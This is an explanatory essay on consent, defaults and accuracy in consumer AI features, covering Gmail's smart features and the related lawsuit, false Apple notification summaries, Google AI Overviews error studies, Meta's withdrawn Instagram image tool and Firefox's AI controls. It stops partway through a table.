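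Google says that connecting the apps is entirely opt-in and that it will not base ads directly on the inbox. It also says that advertisers get no access to the inbox and that it does not personalise ads by sensitive categories such as health or religion. But the community site anoni.net, in *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), found a sentence on Google's help page that allows Google to use the summaries, excerpts and inferences to show ads. A summary of a short email can contain the whole email, so the promise not to use the inbox "directly" does not exclude much.

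People who connected Gmail before October did so under the old policy, but according to The Verge, they may now see ads shaped by their messages. As with Gemini and the smart features, users agreed to one thing and Google later added another. Ghedin (2026), in *Blink and you missed it*, doubts that people always make this choice deliberately, because Google prompts them so often to try its AI features. A single connection also covers Maps, Shopping, Flights and Google's other search services, which is probably more than someone asking about a restaurant has in mind.

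### Off by default in some countries

Google leaves all smart features off by default for people living in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Japan. Elsewhere, including the United States, they are generally on by default. Europe's stricter consent rules are part of the reason.

Jones warned everyone using Gmail, but how wrong he was depended on where they lived. By Google's account, a user in France had not been opted in to the smart features, and their email had not been used to train Gemini. A user in Ohio probably did have the features on without having asked for them, so only the claim about training was mistaken.

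Malwarebytes muddled this in its correction. It reported Google's claim that the settings were opt-in but didn't explain that this depends on where the user lives, so an American reader could be wrongly reassured. It also kept a sentence from the old article warning that "AI training may continue" unless users turned off both settings.

Brinkmann found smart features switched on in one of his accounts, although Google says they are off by default in the EU. Google's *Turn on or off Gmail, Chat, and Meet smart features and personalization* describes a pop-up that asks users at organisations in Europe and Japan to choose. Brinkmann may have accepted a similar prompt and forgotten it, or Google may have made a mistake, and users who find a setting on usually can't tell who turned it on.

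Where the features are off by default, turning them on also lets Google use people's data to improve them. Google asks Europeans for consent to run the features, but for improving them it relies on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that requires no separate consent.

Comparing regions with different defaults could show how much people want these features. If Google published the share of users who turn them on in Germany and the share who leave them on in the United States, the gap would give a rough idea of how much American use comes from the default, though different attitudes to privacy would account for some of it.

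### The lawsuit

A week before Jones's post, Gmail users sued Google in a federal court in California. *Thele v. Google* is a proposed class action, in which the plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position. According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), they alleged that Google had offered Gemini as an opt-in tool and then switched it on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts around 10 October 2025. In the complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), they accused Google of using Gemini to "access and exploit the entire recorded history" of users' private communications. Their main claim relied on a 1967 California law against secret wiretapping.

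The lawsuit was about access and consent, while Jones's subject was AI training. The two stories were easy to mix up, and Malwarebytes named the lawsuit as one source of the confusion.

Google asked the court in January 2026 to dismiss the case, and Judge Noel Wise dismissed it on 7 July. American federal courts hear cases only from people who have suffered a concrete harm, and the two plaintiffs had described what Gemini could read without showing that it had read anything of theirs. Wise noted that they had not seen their data being used, for example through "targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services" (quoted in Reuters, *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims*, 2026). Wise also refused to consider an order against future harm because, as the defence lawyer Wen explains, the plaintiffs could remove the risk by turning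 the feature off.

The ruling did not decide whether Google had switched Gemini on without asking, and Wise allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users files amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported on 18 August that the plaintiffs had filed a new complaint accusing Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in. No ruling on that complaint has been reported.

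The court's test is hard to meet when users can't observe the risk. Plaintiffs would have no evidence to bring to court whether an AI had read their messages and kept nothing or the messages had been secretly misused. Google's records could show which had happened, but plaintiffs normally get to see a company's records only after their case has survived a motion to dismiss. There is still a case for the rule, because without it anyone could sue over any feature that might in theory do harm, and the Gmail alarm shows how far people's fears can run ahead of the evidence. But the rule also means that courts will often be unable to tell users whether they were right to worry.

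### When distrust is a good guide

The alarm came back in May 2026, when Lori Greiner, an investor on the television programme *Shark Tank*, warned on Instagram that Google was "allowing AI to scan every single one of your emails". Shein (2026), in *1.8 Billion Gmail Users May Want to Check This AI Privacy Setting*, links the post to two personalisation options that Google had just announced for Gmail's writing assistant. Greiner's claim was closer to the truth than Jones's, because Gmail's software has always scanned messages, if only to catch spam. WTOP compares this to an accountant, who has to see a client's finances to do the taxes. The comparison works well for the spam filter but less well for Gemini, which many users never asked for.

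People who know nothing about Google's systems and have no time to learn can sensibly act on distrust when a precaution means giving up little. If they leave Gmail unconnected from Search, they lose a few personal suggestions but keep excerpts of their email from being used for training. Google itself advises this for confidential mail. To make that choice, they only need to believe that Google's interests may differ from their own.

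Distrust misleads people when they use it in place of facts. Many people took "Google would do this", an opinion about the company's character, to mean "Google has done this". They could have checked that claim against the documentation, as Malwarebytes did two days late.

The alarm also drew people's attention to the wrong setting. The viral advice concerned the smart features, but parts of emails can end up in training data through Personal Intelligence. PC Gamer's *Google isn't scanning your Gmail to train Gemini*, published after Greiner's post, introduced Personal Intelligence as something its readers might have heard less about.

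Distrust of Google worked better as a forecast of its policy. Before October 2026, the technology journalist Newman asked Google how a new AI feature in Gmail related to its advertising. At the time, Google's policy ruled out ads based on Gmail, and Newman suggested watching whether that changed. Lena Cohen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Newman that it was "unacceptable" for users to depend on a journalist's question to find out. Google later added its exception to that policy. One correct forecast is weak evidence, and sceptics have made many predictions that never came true, but a vendor's incentives are probably a better guide to its next policy than to what its software is doing today.

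The false alarm may also have made the later change harder to notice. People who learned in November 2025 that a warning about Gmail was wrong had some reason to ignore the next warning, which was about advertising and was accurate.

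## AI summaries in iPhone notifications and Google Search

People may worry too little about AI summaries because the errors appear in places they already trust, such as a BBC news alert or the top of a Google results page. Gmail users made the opposite mistake when they were alarmed by something Google was not doing. Italian workers rated browsing the internet the least risky of seven digital hazards, and few people would think to put a phone notification on such a list.

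### False headlines under the BBC's name

Apple introduced notification summaries on the iPhone in 2024 with iOS 18.1. When one app has sent several alerts, an AI model condenses them into a few lines shown on top of the stack. Willison (2024), a software developer, understood that a small model on the phone writes the summaries, and criticised Apple for condensing headlines without human review.

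In December 2024, the week the feature reached Britain, an iPhone notification summary under the name of BBC News read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Police had arrested Mangione over the killing of Brian Thompson, a health insurance executive, in New York. He had not shot himself, and the BBC had not reported that he had. The same summary correctly described two other stories, about Syria and South Korea.

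A similar mistake had appeared on 21 November, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. A summary of three New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested", but the International Criminal Court had only issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not verify the screenshot of the summary that an American journalist had posted.

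The BBC asked Apple to fix the problem, saying that audiences must be able to trust anything published in its name, including notifications. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to drop the feature. MacTrast's *Apple Faces Heavy Criticism Following AI-Generated False News Headline Summaries* quotes the group's view that generative AI services are "still too immature".

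Apple paused the summaries for news and entertainment apps in January 2025, in a test version of iOS 18.3. It also put the remaining summaries in italics and made them easier to turn off for a single app, according to Brome (2025), *Apple Pausing AI Notification Summaries for News*. A new set-up screen warned that the feature would "occasionally make mistakes that could misrepresent the meaning of the original notification", according to iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment*.

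Summaries of text messages and emails continued, although people had reported mistakes in those too. A publisher can see when a summary garbles its headline and has a reason to complain, but only the recipient sees a garbled summary of a text message, and they may never notice the error.

News summaries came back in July 2025, in a test version of iOS 26. MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) describes a pop-up in which users choose the categories of app to summarise. The news summaries are in italics and labelled as written by Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features. Users who choose news see a bright red warning, quoted in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*: "Summarization may change the meaning of original headlines. Verify information."

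Reports disagree about whether AI news summaries are on by default. iDownloadBlog's *iOS 26 beta 4 revives AI-summarized news notifications on your iPhone* says they come on automatically for anyone who updates and turns on Apple Intelligence. Apple kept the feature in the final version of iOS 26.

### How Google puts an answer above the links

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) describes how Google produces AI Overviews, the AI answers in its search results. Google first decides whether an AI answer would add anything to the ordinary results and whether it is confident enough in the quality. A version of Gemini then writes a short answer from web pages that Google's search systems have retrieved, with links to those pages as sources. The answer appears above the ordinary results, though sometimes below an advertisement.

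Google argues that its AI answers are less likely to contain invented facts than those of a chatbot working from memory, because they are written from retrieved pages. It shows them without users asking and does not publish its criteria for when to do so. In the researchers' sample, 13.7 per cent of all searches brought up an AI answer, but 64.7 per cent of searches phrased as questions did. A search for "how long does cooked rice keep" is therefore much more likely to bring one up than a search for "rice storage".

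Nearly 30 per cent of the websites cited in the AI answers did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search, so scrolling down is also an imperfect way to check an answer.

### How often the answers are wrong

An AI answer can be false, or it can include claims that the pages it cites do not support. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the user can't confirm it by following the links. Three measurements from 2026 cover one or both of these failures.

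Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States in March and April, and collected 7,583 AI answers. An AI model split the answers into 98,020 individual claims, compared each with the full text of the cited pages, and classified 11.0 per cent as unsupported. Most of these did not appear on any cited page, but a cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent of all claims. According to one answer, the Artemis II mission would orbit the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would only loop around it.

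Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98. The researchers had not collected social media pages, so some claims based on those pages counted as unsupported. If all these doubtful claims were supported, the rate of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3 per cent.

The second measurement comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested Google's AI answers at the request of the New York Times. Oumi asked Google questions with known answers (Webb, 2026, *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). About 91 per cent of the AI answers were correct, but only 39 per cent were both correct and fully supported by their sources.

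Google said the study had "serious holes", according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Its spokesman objected that the question set contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. The second objection is a good one, because the set consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower. In May, Google replaced Gemini 3, the model Oumi tested, as its most capable model.

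The newest figures come from *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and got an AI answer to 96.4 per cent of them. Another AI model graded the answers using marking schemes that doctors had written.

| Study | Questions | Statements supported by the cited pages | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending searches | 89% | Not measured |
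| Webb | Hard factual questions | 67% | 91% of answers correct |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions, often long | about 57% | 93% passed a general check for false information |

The first two figures for support differ partly because Oumi compared claims only with the linked passages, whereas Xu and colleagues used whole pages. The health figure is an estimate, corrected because the checking software was stricter than human readers, and the true value could plausibly be between 45 and 69 per cent.

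The 93 per cent in the last row makes the AI answers look better than they were. For 2,065 of the health questions, the doctors had named in advance wrong or harmful claims that an answer should avoid, and 22.2 per cent of the AI answers made at least one. Some of these answers had passed the general check. The AI answers did better on emergencies, telling people to get care urgently enough in 94.9 per cent of cases.

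Agnoli and colleagues also found that well-supported answers were no more accurate than poorly supported ones, and that answers with no citations scored about as well as the rest. The links under an answer are therefore a poor guide to whether it is right.

The questions were longer than most Google searches, but the researchers got similar results when they kept only the shorter ones.

### How often people click a source

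In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded 68,879 Google searches by 900 American adults who had agreed to install tracking software. It reran each search in April, and about 18 per cent produced an AI summary.

| After a search | With an AI answer | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source in the AI answer | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

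These figures, from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, do not prove that the AI answers caused the difference. Google tends to show AI answers to people who ask questions, and these people may click less than those looking for a particular website. For this reason, the later paper on the same data, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), makes no causal claim.

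In *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen used a browser extension to randomly show people Google with or without AI answers. According to PPC Land, 1,065 people took part. On searches where an AI answer would appear, showing it cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 per cent and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 34.5 per cent.

When someone doesn't click on a source, that doesn't mean they failed to check the answer. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues at Microsoft point out that people often stop searching because they have found what they wanted. Before AI answers, most clicks weren't checks either, because people clicked to get the answer. But they also saw who had written the page, when, and what else it said, without meaning to check anything. Now, people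 who want to know these things have to decide to look for them.

### Why a trusted place hides mistakes

A person who has received accurate BBC alerts for years has good reason to believe the next one. An AI summary appears in the same place under the same name, so it benefits from trust that the BBC earned. Google's AI answers similarly benefit from the reputation of its search results. The computer scientist David Bader, quoted in The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026), describes errors delivered with "the visual authority of the world's most trusted search engine".

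Wrong summaries also read exactly like right ones. Some mistakes are obviously absurd, as when Google's AI answers suggested in 2024 that people use non-toxic glue to stick cheese to pizza. But the false headline about Mangione was believable. Readers had to open the BBC's own alert to discover the error, and most people open alerts out of interest rather than doubt.

People therefore hear mostly about mistakes that are funny or that anger a large publisher, and both kinds are probably rare. This may lead them to think they would notice an error. It fits the Waso survey, in which Americans readily named invented facts as something that could go wrong with a chatbot, though knowing that chatbots can invent facts does not help people identify which summaries to doubt.

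The claim that a trusted name makes people less cautious is still more a reasonable guess than a finding. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people use AI advice and found that researchers had barely studied the effect of an organisation's branding. A simple test would be to show one group a false summary under the BBC's name and another group the same summary under an unfamiliar name, then count how many people in each group opened the original.

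### Whether people check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, directly tested whether people check a chatbot's answers. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Participants could click a button to search the web for the question, and a browser extension recorded every page they visited.

Of the 199 people, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for all six questions, 63 for none, and the other 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right had no measurable effect on whether people checked its answers. People checked less if they already trusted chatbots and more if they thought a question was hard for a chatbot.

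Visiting ordinary websites did not make participants more accurate, but consulting another AI tool did. The websites may not have helped because the researchers deliberately chose questions on which web sources conflict or mislead. The experiment therefore can't show that checking a news summary would be useless, since the original headline is one tap away and shows whether the summary is right.

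The participants also knew that they were being tested, had installed tracking software and could earn a small bonus for correct answers. People glancing at a phone have less reason to check than these participants did. In another study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using several AI chat systems clicked or hovered over the references less than 25 per cent of the time, yet remained satisfied with the answers.

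### Warnings and other cues

Apple first marked its summaries with a small icon, which let users who knew its meaning distinguish a summary from an ordinary alert but did not warn them that the summary might be wrong. In iOS 26, red text gives that warning while the user is deciding whether to turn the feature on. iDrop News' *AI News Summaries Return in iOS 26 Beta 4* reports that there are no other explicit warnings after that screen, so a user who receives a false headline months later sees only italics and a label. Google's disclaimer that AI responses may include mistakes is better timed because it appears under every answer.

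Neither is likely to have much effect. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students who saw ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice. In another, information about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular false claims they read.

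A general warning doesn't help people decide which answers to doubt. They can check every answer, which uses up the time the feature was meant to save, or check none. More specific help seems to work better. People caught more errors when researchers told them where an AI system tended to fail. Links to sources made checking easier, so people were less likely to rely on wrong answers.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of helping people judge facts that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Participants who read an AI-written explanation worked quickly but were less likely to notice errors. An explanation can make a wrong answer seem complete without giving the reader anything to check it against.

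On this evidence, Apple would probably prevent more mistakes by showing the original headline for stories about deaths, arrests or election results than by making its warning larger or redder. No published experiment has tested either change on real notifications.

Vendors also can't count on a warning to protect them from responsibility. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, although the correct information was elsewhere on its website. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false AI answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

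Other parts of a design can unintentionally lower perceived risk. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University had 216 people sign up for a simulated fitness app. Some versions asked plain questions, while others built each message on the user's last reply or let people click and zoom in on images. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* reports that people found the more interactive versions more playful and worried less about their privacy when using them.

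Conversation seems to have absorbed people's attention, although the researchers had expected it to make them more alert. The app asked for personal information either way, so only the feeling of risk had changed. The result applies more naturally to an assistant that people talk to, such as Gemini in Gmail, than to a notification summary, which isn't playful. The researchers suggest interrupting such conversations with a pop-up, such as a request to rate the experience, to give people a moment to think about what they are sharing.

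### How a small error rate adds up

Defenders of summaries can reply that they save time and that most are correct, which does seem to be true. Even the notification that got the Mangione story wrong got its other two stories right, and Google's answers were right about nine times in ten on questions chosen to be difficult. None of the studies measured how often people would have got a wrong answer from the ordinary links, so they don't show that search has become less reliable.

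The evidence that people benefit is weaker than the argument implies. Agarwal and Sen found that users were no more satisfied with search when it included AI answers. But satisfaction doesn't measure time saved, and a person with 60 unread alerts may value a summary more than someone asking Google one question.

A low error rate also means something different for one summary than for a year of them. Apple hasn't said how many reports of errors it has received, so suppose that 1 per cent of summaries are seriously wrong and that someone reads 20 a day. If the errors are independent of one another, the chance of meeting at least one on a given day is

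1 − 0.99²⁰ = 0.18

and the chance over a week, with 140 summaries, is 1 − 0.99¹⁴⁰, or about 0.76. Over a year the person reads 7,300 summaries, of which about 73 are wrong.

Now suppose the person opens the original alert for one summary in 20, chosen without regard to whether the summary is right. They will find three or four of the 73 errors. If they assume every summary they didn't check is correct, they will estimate the error rate at about 1 in 2,000, when it is 1 in 100. They would get the right figure by counting only the summaries they had checked, but hardly anyone keeps that count.

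Most of the roughly 69 undiscovered errors would probably do no harm. They might concern a football transfer or a delayed parcel, and a reader who cared would soon learn the truth elsewhere. Harm is more likely when a reader acts at once on a single summary, as a parent might after asking Google about a child's bumped head. In the health study, one AI answer to such a question included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the pages it cited.

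## Instagram photos in Meta's image generator: on by default, withdrawn in three days

In July 2026 Meta, which owns Instagram, launched an AI feature that let users make new pictures from the photos on any adult's public Instagram account without asking the owner. Meta withdrew it after three days. The feature's risks fell mainly on people who weren't using it, whereas a wrong AI summary misleads the person who reads it.

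### What the tool did

Muse Image is an AI model that generates and edits pictures. On 7 July Meta built it into its assistant, Meta AI, and into parts of Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta AI users could type an @ sign and the name of a public Instagram account, and the model would use that account's photos to make a new picture. In its original announcement, quoted in Thurrott's *Meta’s New AI Image Generator Can Use Public Instagram Photos*, Meta suggested event invitations as one use and promised account owners "an easy setting to turn this feature off at any time".

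The setting was in the Instagram app, under "Sharing and reuse", with one switch for posts and another for reels (short videos). MacRumors' *Stop Others Using Your Instagram Photos in AI Prompts* (2026) told readers who couldn't find the switches to look again in a day or two, because Meta was still adding them. The label beside the switches covered ordinary reuse on Instagram as well as AI features, so an owner who was happy to allow remixes but didn't want AI pictures apparently had to refuse both.

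Meta excluded private accounts and those of under-18s. Engadget's *Here's how to block Meta from using your Instagram pictures* reports that the setting was on by default for its writer in France, where Google leaves Gmail's smart features off by default.

Instagram notifies owners when a public account reuses their content in a remix or a sticker, but Meta said on its support page that it would not notify them about content made with its AI features. Turning off the setting didn't delete pictures people had already made.

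### Who objected

Instagram users soon posted instructions for opting out (Veiga, *Amid criticism, Meta reins in new AI tool*, 2026). The actor Hannah Einbinder pointed out on Instagram that Meta had turned the feature on automatically and urged people to turn it off. On 9 July the actors' union SAG-AFTRA gave its members the same advice. It called anything short of "a clear and conspicuous opt-in" unacceptable (The Straits Times, *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash*, 2026). The talent agency CAA also asked for opt-in. Performers had a commercial reason to object because they earn their living from their faces, but the campaign group Public Citizen made the same complaint on behalf of everyone with a public account (*Meta AI Image Generation Feature Is an Egregious Invasion of User Privacy*).

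A Meta spokesperson, quoted in Tubefilter's *Meta’s latest feature uses Instagram content for AI fodder* (2026), replied that adults could opt out "with just a couple clicks". Meta also said the tool had protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026).

On the afternoon of 10 July, Meta updated its announcement, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), to say that the feature was no longer available. It wrote that it had meant to offer a useful creative tool and give people control over their public content, but had heard that the feature "missed the mark". The rest of Muse Image remained available. PPC Land (2026) noted that Meta did not disclose how many pictures people had made with the feature or how many accounts' photos they had used.

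The warnings about Muse Image were accurate, unlike the claim about Gmail and AI training, and users could confirm the main point in their own settings. That probably made Meta's position harder to defend. But the loudest objections came from performers, campaigners and politicians, and nobody surveyed ordinary users during those three days. The speed of the withdrawal therefore shows how much pressure Meta felt, but it doesn't show what most users thought.

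### The person in the picture

In most of the earlier cases, the person exposed to the risk could also expect some benefit. Someone who turns on Recall may lose private records to a thief, but may also find a lost document. People in the German survey gave benefit more weight than risk, but with Muse Image only the user who got the picture benefited, not the person whose photos went into it.

The people in the pictures hadn't chosen the risk in Starr's sense either, and a count of the feature's users would have left them out. They also couldn't easily find out what had happened, because a user could download the picture or send it in a private chat, where its subject would never see it. A case from June 2026 suggests that such changes are hard to notice even in public. According to PPC Land, Meta had enrolled the outdoor retailer REI, without its knowledge, in a different AI tool that altered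 pictures in its advertisements. One advertisement showed a visibly deformed bicycle on Instagram for about a week before REI's marketing team, which was looking at the company's advertisements, spotted it.

Some people in the photos had no setting to turn off, because the photos were on someone else's account. Meta excluded children's accounts, but children also appear in photos that adults post, as a commentator named Krajcir pointed out on the television station TMJ4. A friend photographed at a wedding has the same problem. Signal had blocked Recall to protect people in much the same position.

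### What was new about using a public photo

Meta could fairly argue that the photos were already public. Techopedia points out that a stranger could always download them and put them into a separate AI tool. Anyone determined to make a cruel picture of an ex-partner could therefore do so both before 7 July and after 10 July. Meta's protections might even have stopped some pictures that another tool would have made.

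Having strangers see a photo is still a different exposure from having them use it to generate new images. Someone who looks at a holiday photo sees what its owner chose to show. A generated picture can put the same face in a place the person never visited or beside someone they never met, and other people may take it for a real photo. Krajcir similarly said that most people are used to others viewing or sharing a public photo but not to someone using it "to create a whole new image".

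Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told the Washington Examiner (*Privacy advocates fret over Meta image tool that works on public accounts*, 2026) that the tool was a new use of photos people had been posting for years, and that nobody had this use in mind when they signed up. Owners could make their accounts private, but a musician or a small shop would then lose the audience that made the account useful.

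Meta had also removed most of the work of making these pictures. Saving someone's photos and uploading them to another service takes a few minutes and some intent, while typing a name takes seconds and can be done on a whim. The change makes little difference to a determined abuser, but it could greatly increase the number of pictures people make as a joke. Research on defaults gives some reason to think that small differences in effort have large effects on what people do.

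### How strong defaults are

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. On average, preselecting an option shifted decisions towards it by 0.68 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). A standard deviation is a measure of how widely people differ.

*Defaults Are Not the Same by Default*, in Behavioral Scientist, translates the average default effect into a difference of about 27 per cent in choices between two options. If people's inclination to agree follows a bell curve and 37 out of 100 agree when they must opt in, a default effect of 0.68 would leave about 63 in when they must opt out. The gain would be smaller for something few people want. If only 5 per cent would opt in, the same shift would raise the share to about 17 per cent.

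The average hides a wide spread. White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, point out that 98 per cent of the variation between the studies reflected real differences rather than chance, and that many found no effect or the opposite one. The published interval describes only the uncertainty about the average, but it allows a rough estimate of the spread. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.077, and if the studies count roughly equally, the standard deviation between their effects is

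0.077 × √58 ≈ 0.58

About two thirds of default effects would then lie between 0.1 and 1.3, and about one in eight would be below zero, so a vendor cannot infer the effect of its own setting from the average.

The average is probably too high as well, because journals are more likely to publish striking results. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed more than 200 studies of nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. After correcting for this bias, they found no evidence that nudges work in general. Defaults are only one kind of nudge, so this doesn't show that defaults fail, but it is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 0.68.

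Evidence on privacy is thinner still. Of the 84 nudges in the meta-analysis *Privacy nudges for disclosure of personal information*, only four were defaults.

*(Un)informed Consent* (Utz and colleagues, 2019), a field study of cookie notices, comes closer to the choice Instagram users faced. It compared different notices on a working website and found that preselected boxes had a large effect on consent. When the notice left the boxes unticked and did not steer visitors, at most 0.1 per cent accepted every category of cookie, and between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent allowed at least one. Most visitors either submitted whatever the notice had preselected or ignored it. These figures overstate how much people dislike cookies because they count everyone who ignored the notice as refusing.

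### Why people keep the default

The usual explanations for why people keep default settings are that changing them takes effort, that people assume the vendor recommends them, and that people feel they own what they already have. Once people regard something as theirs, they want more money to give it up than they would have paid to get it.

The effort of opting out explains the Instagram case best. Meta's "couple clicks" was accurate only for someone who already knew where to go. Everyone else first had to hear of Muse Image, learn that it affected people who didn't use it, and find the right menu. A default can work as an implied recommendation only for people who see the setting, and probably few account owners had.

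Users' sense of ownership may have worked against Meta. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains the effect of ownership through prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and feel losses more strongly. The default can set that reference point, so people see tracking as a loss when it is off by default, but see privacy as a gain when tracking is on by default. When a vendor changes an existing product, however, users already have a reference point. Instagram users thought of their faces as their own, so those who heard of the new setting probably compared it with the previous arrangement and felt that Meta had taken something from them. This would explain how the default could keep most people opted in while angering many of those who noticed it.

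### Reading preferences from defaults

In standard economic theory, people choose what they prefer whatever the default, if changing it takes no money or effort. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) contrasts this with the long dispute over direct marketing, in which firms have favoured opt-out and privacy advocates opt-in, which suggests that both sides expect defaults to affect what people choose.

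In the invented example, 37 out of 100 people turn the feature on when it is opt-in, and 63 leave it on when it is opt-out. If nobody acts against their own wishes, 37 want the feature enough to turn it on, 37 object enough to turn it off, and the other 26 keep whichever setting the vendor chose. A vendor that has tried only opt-out knows that 63 people kept the feature, but not how many of them would have turned it on themselves.

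Those 26 people may have no settled preference. In the second experiment of *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025), participants answered consent requests on different news websites, with designs that nudged them towards refusing. Between designs, 36.1 per cent of participants changed their answer. A default of "Do Not Agree" cut the odds of agreeing by about half (an odds ratio of 0.47). If 60 per cent would otherwise have agreed, about 41 per cent would agree with that default. The nudges didn't make participants feel less in control of their data, so feeling in control is poor evidence that the design didn't affect a choice.

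Some people are also better able to opt out than others. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026), a paper on websites that refuse to let AI companies train on their pages, starts from the hypothesis that professionally managed sites opt out more often because they have the resources to do so. Similarly, an actor with a union and an agent was better placed to hear about Muse Image within two days than a retired teacher with a public account full of photos of grandchildren. If the teacher left the setting on, that would not have meant the teacher minded less.

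### The vendor's case for opt-out

Vendors often defend opt-out by saying that few people find features that are off by default. Instagram's Take a Break feature, introduced in 2021, is good evidence for this. It prompts young users to pause after a set time in the app. An internal document produced in court in August 2026 showed that at one point only 1.8 per cent of teenagers used it, according to Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). In late 2024 Meta turned it on by default for all teenagers' accounts.

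Low use of Take a Break could mean that teenagers did not find it or that they did not want it. When Instagram launched the feature, Mosseri wrote that more than 90 per cent of those who used it kept it on. Lawyers for the states suing Meta objected that he had not mentioned how few people used it. People who seek out a feature are likely to keep it, so the 90 per cent figure is weak evidence about everyone else. The share of teenagers who have turned it off since 2024 would be more informative.

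Even if people leave a feature off only because they don't know about it, this is a reason to turn it on by default only if they would benefit from it. Take a Break might have helped a teenager who never found it, but an Instagram user would have lost nothing by never finding a setting that let strangers use their face in generated images.

Meta had a practical reason to prefer opt-out, though it meant relying on people who had not made a decision. The @-mention tool needed a supply of accounts, and if only 5 per cent of owners had opted in, about 19 out of 20 attempts to name an account at random would have failed. This may be why Meta withdrew the tool instead of making it opt-in as CAA had asked, but Meta did not give this as a reason.

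Meta could also have made the opt-in choice easy to find by presenting it to owners of public accounts the next time they opened Instagram, with neither answer preselected. Or it could have sent the owner a request each time someone named their account, showing them the proposed picture before the user received it. With that second option, friends making a birthday invitation would have had to wait for a reply, and strangers would often have received no reply.

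## Firefox's switch for turning off AI

Meta withdrew its Instagram tool after three days, too soon to show how many people would have used the setting that turned it off. Mozilla has published such a figure for its Firefox web browser. In 2026 it gave users a single switch that blocks all of Firefox's generative AI features, and about 1 per cent of them used it. Perhaps most people don't mind AI in their browser, but several other explanations also fit the number.

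### A promise that did not prevent the backlash

On 16 December 2025 Mozilla's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, wrote that Firefox would become "a modern AI browser". In the same message he promised that AI "should always be a choice" (quoted in BusinessGhana's *AI is coming to Firefox but…*) and that people could easily turn it off.

Firefox users objected anyway. One posted an open letter to Enzor-DeMeo on Reddit, arguing, according to PhoneArena, that Firefox didn't need AI and that Mozilla should fix broken functions. Tangermann's *After Outcry, Firefox Promises "Kill Switch" That Turns Off All AI Features* quotes another user who had never seen a company "so astoundingly out of touch".

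Many of these people had chosen Firefox over their computer's default browser for privacy, so a change of direction probably bothered them more than it would have bothered Chrome users. The announcement was also vague. TechRadar's *Firefox responds to AI backlash by promising a 'kill switch'* points out that Enzor-DeMeo never explained what an "AI browser" was, which left "people's anxiety to fill the void".

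Within three days Enzor-DeMeo promised on Reddit that "a real kill switch" would arrive in early 2026. Jake Archibald, who handles Mozilla's relations with web developers, added that all AI features would be opt-in and that the switch would remove them for good. Mozilla had already been planning the switch. Staff were calling it the "kill switch" among themselves, according to Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*, and Enzor-DeMeo later said the complaints had made him bring it forward.

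### What the switch covers

The controls arrived on 24 February 2026 with Firefox 148 for desktop computers. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* (2026) lists five features that users can manage separately.

| Feature | What it does |
|---|---|
| Translations | Translates web pages |
| Alt text in PDFs | Describes images for people who can't see them |
| Tab groups | Suggests which open pages belong together, and a name for the group |
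| Link previews | Shows the key points of a page before the user opens it |
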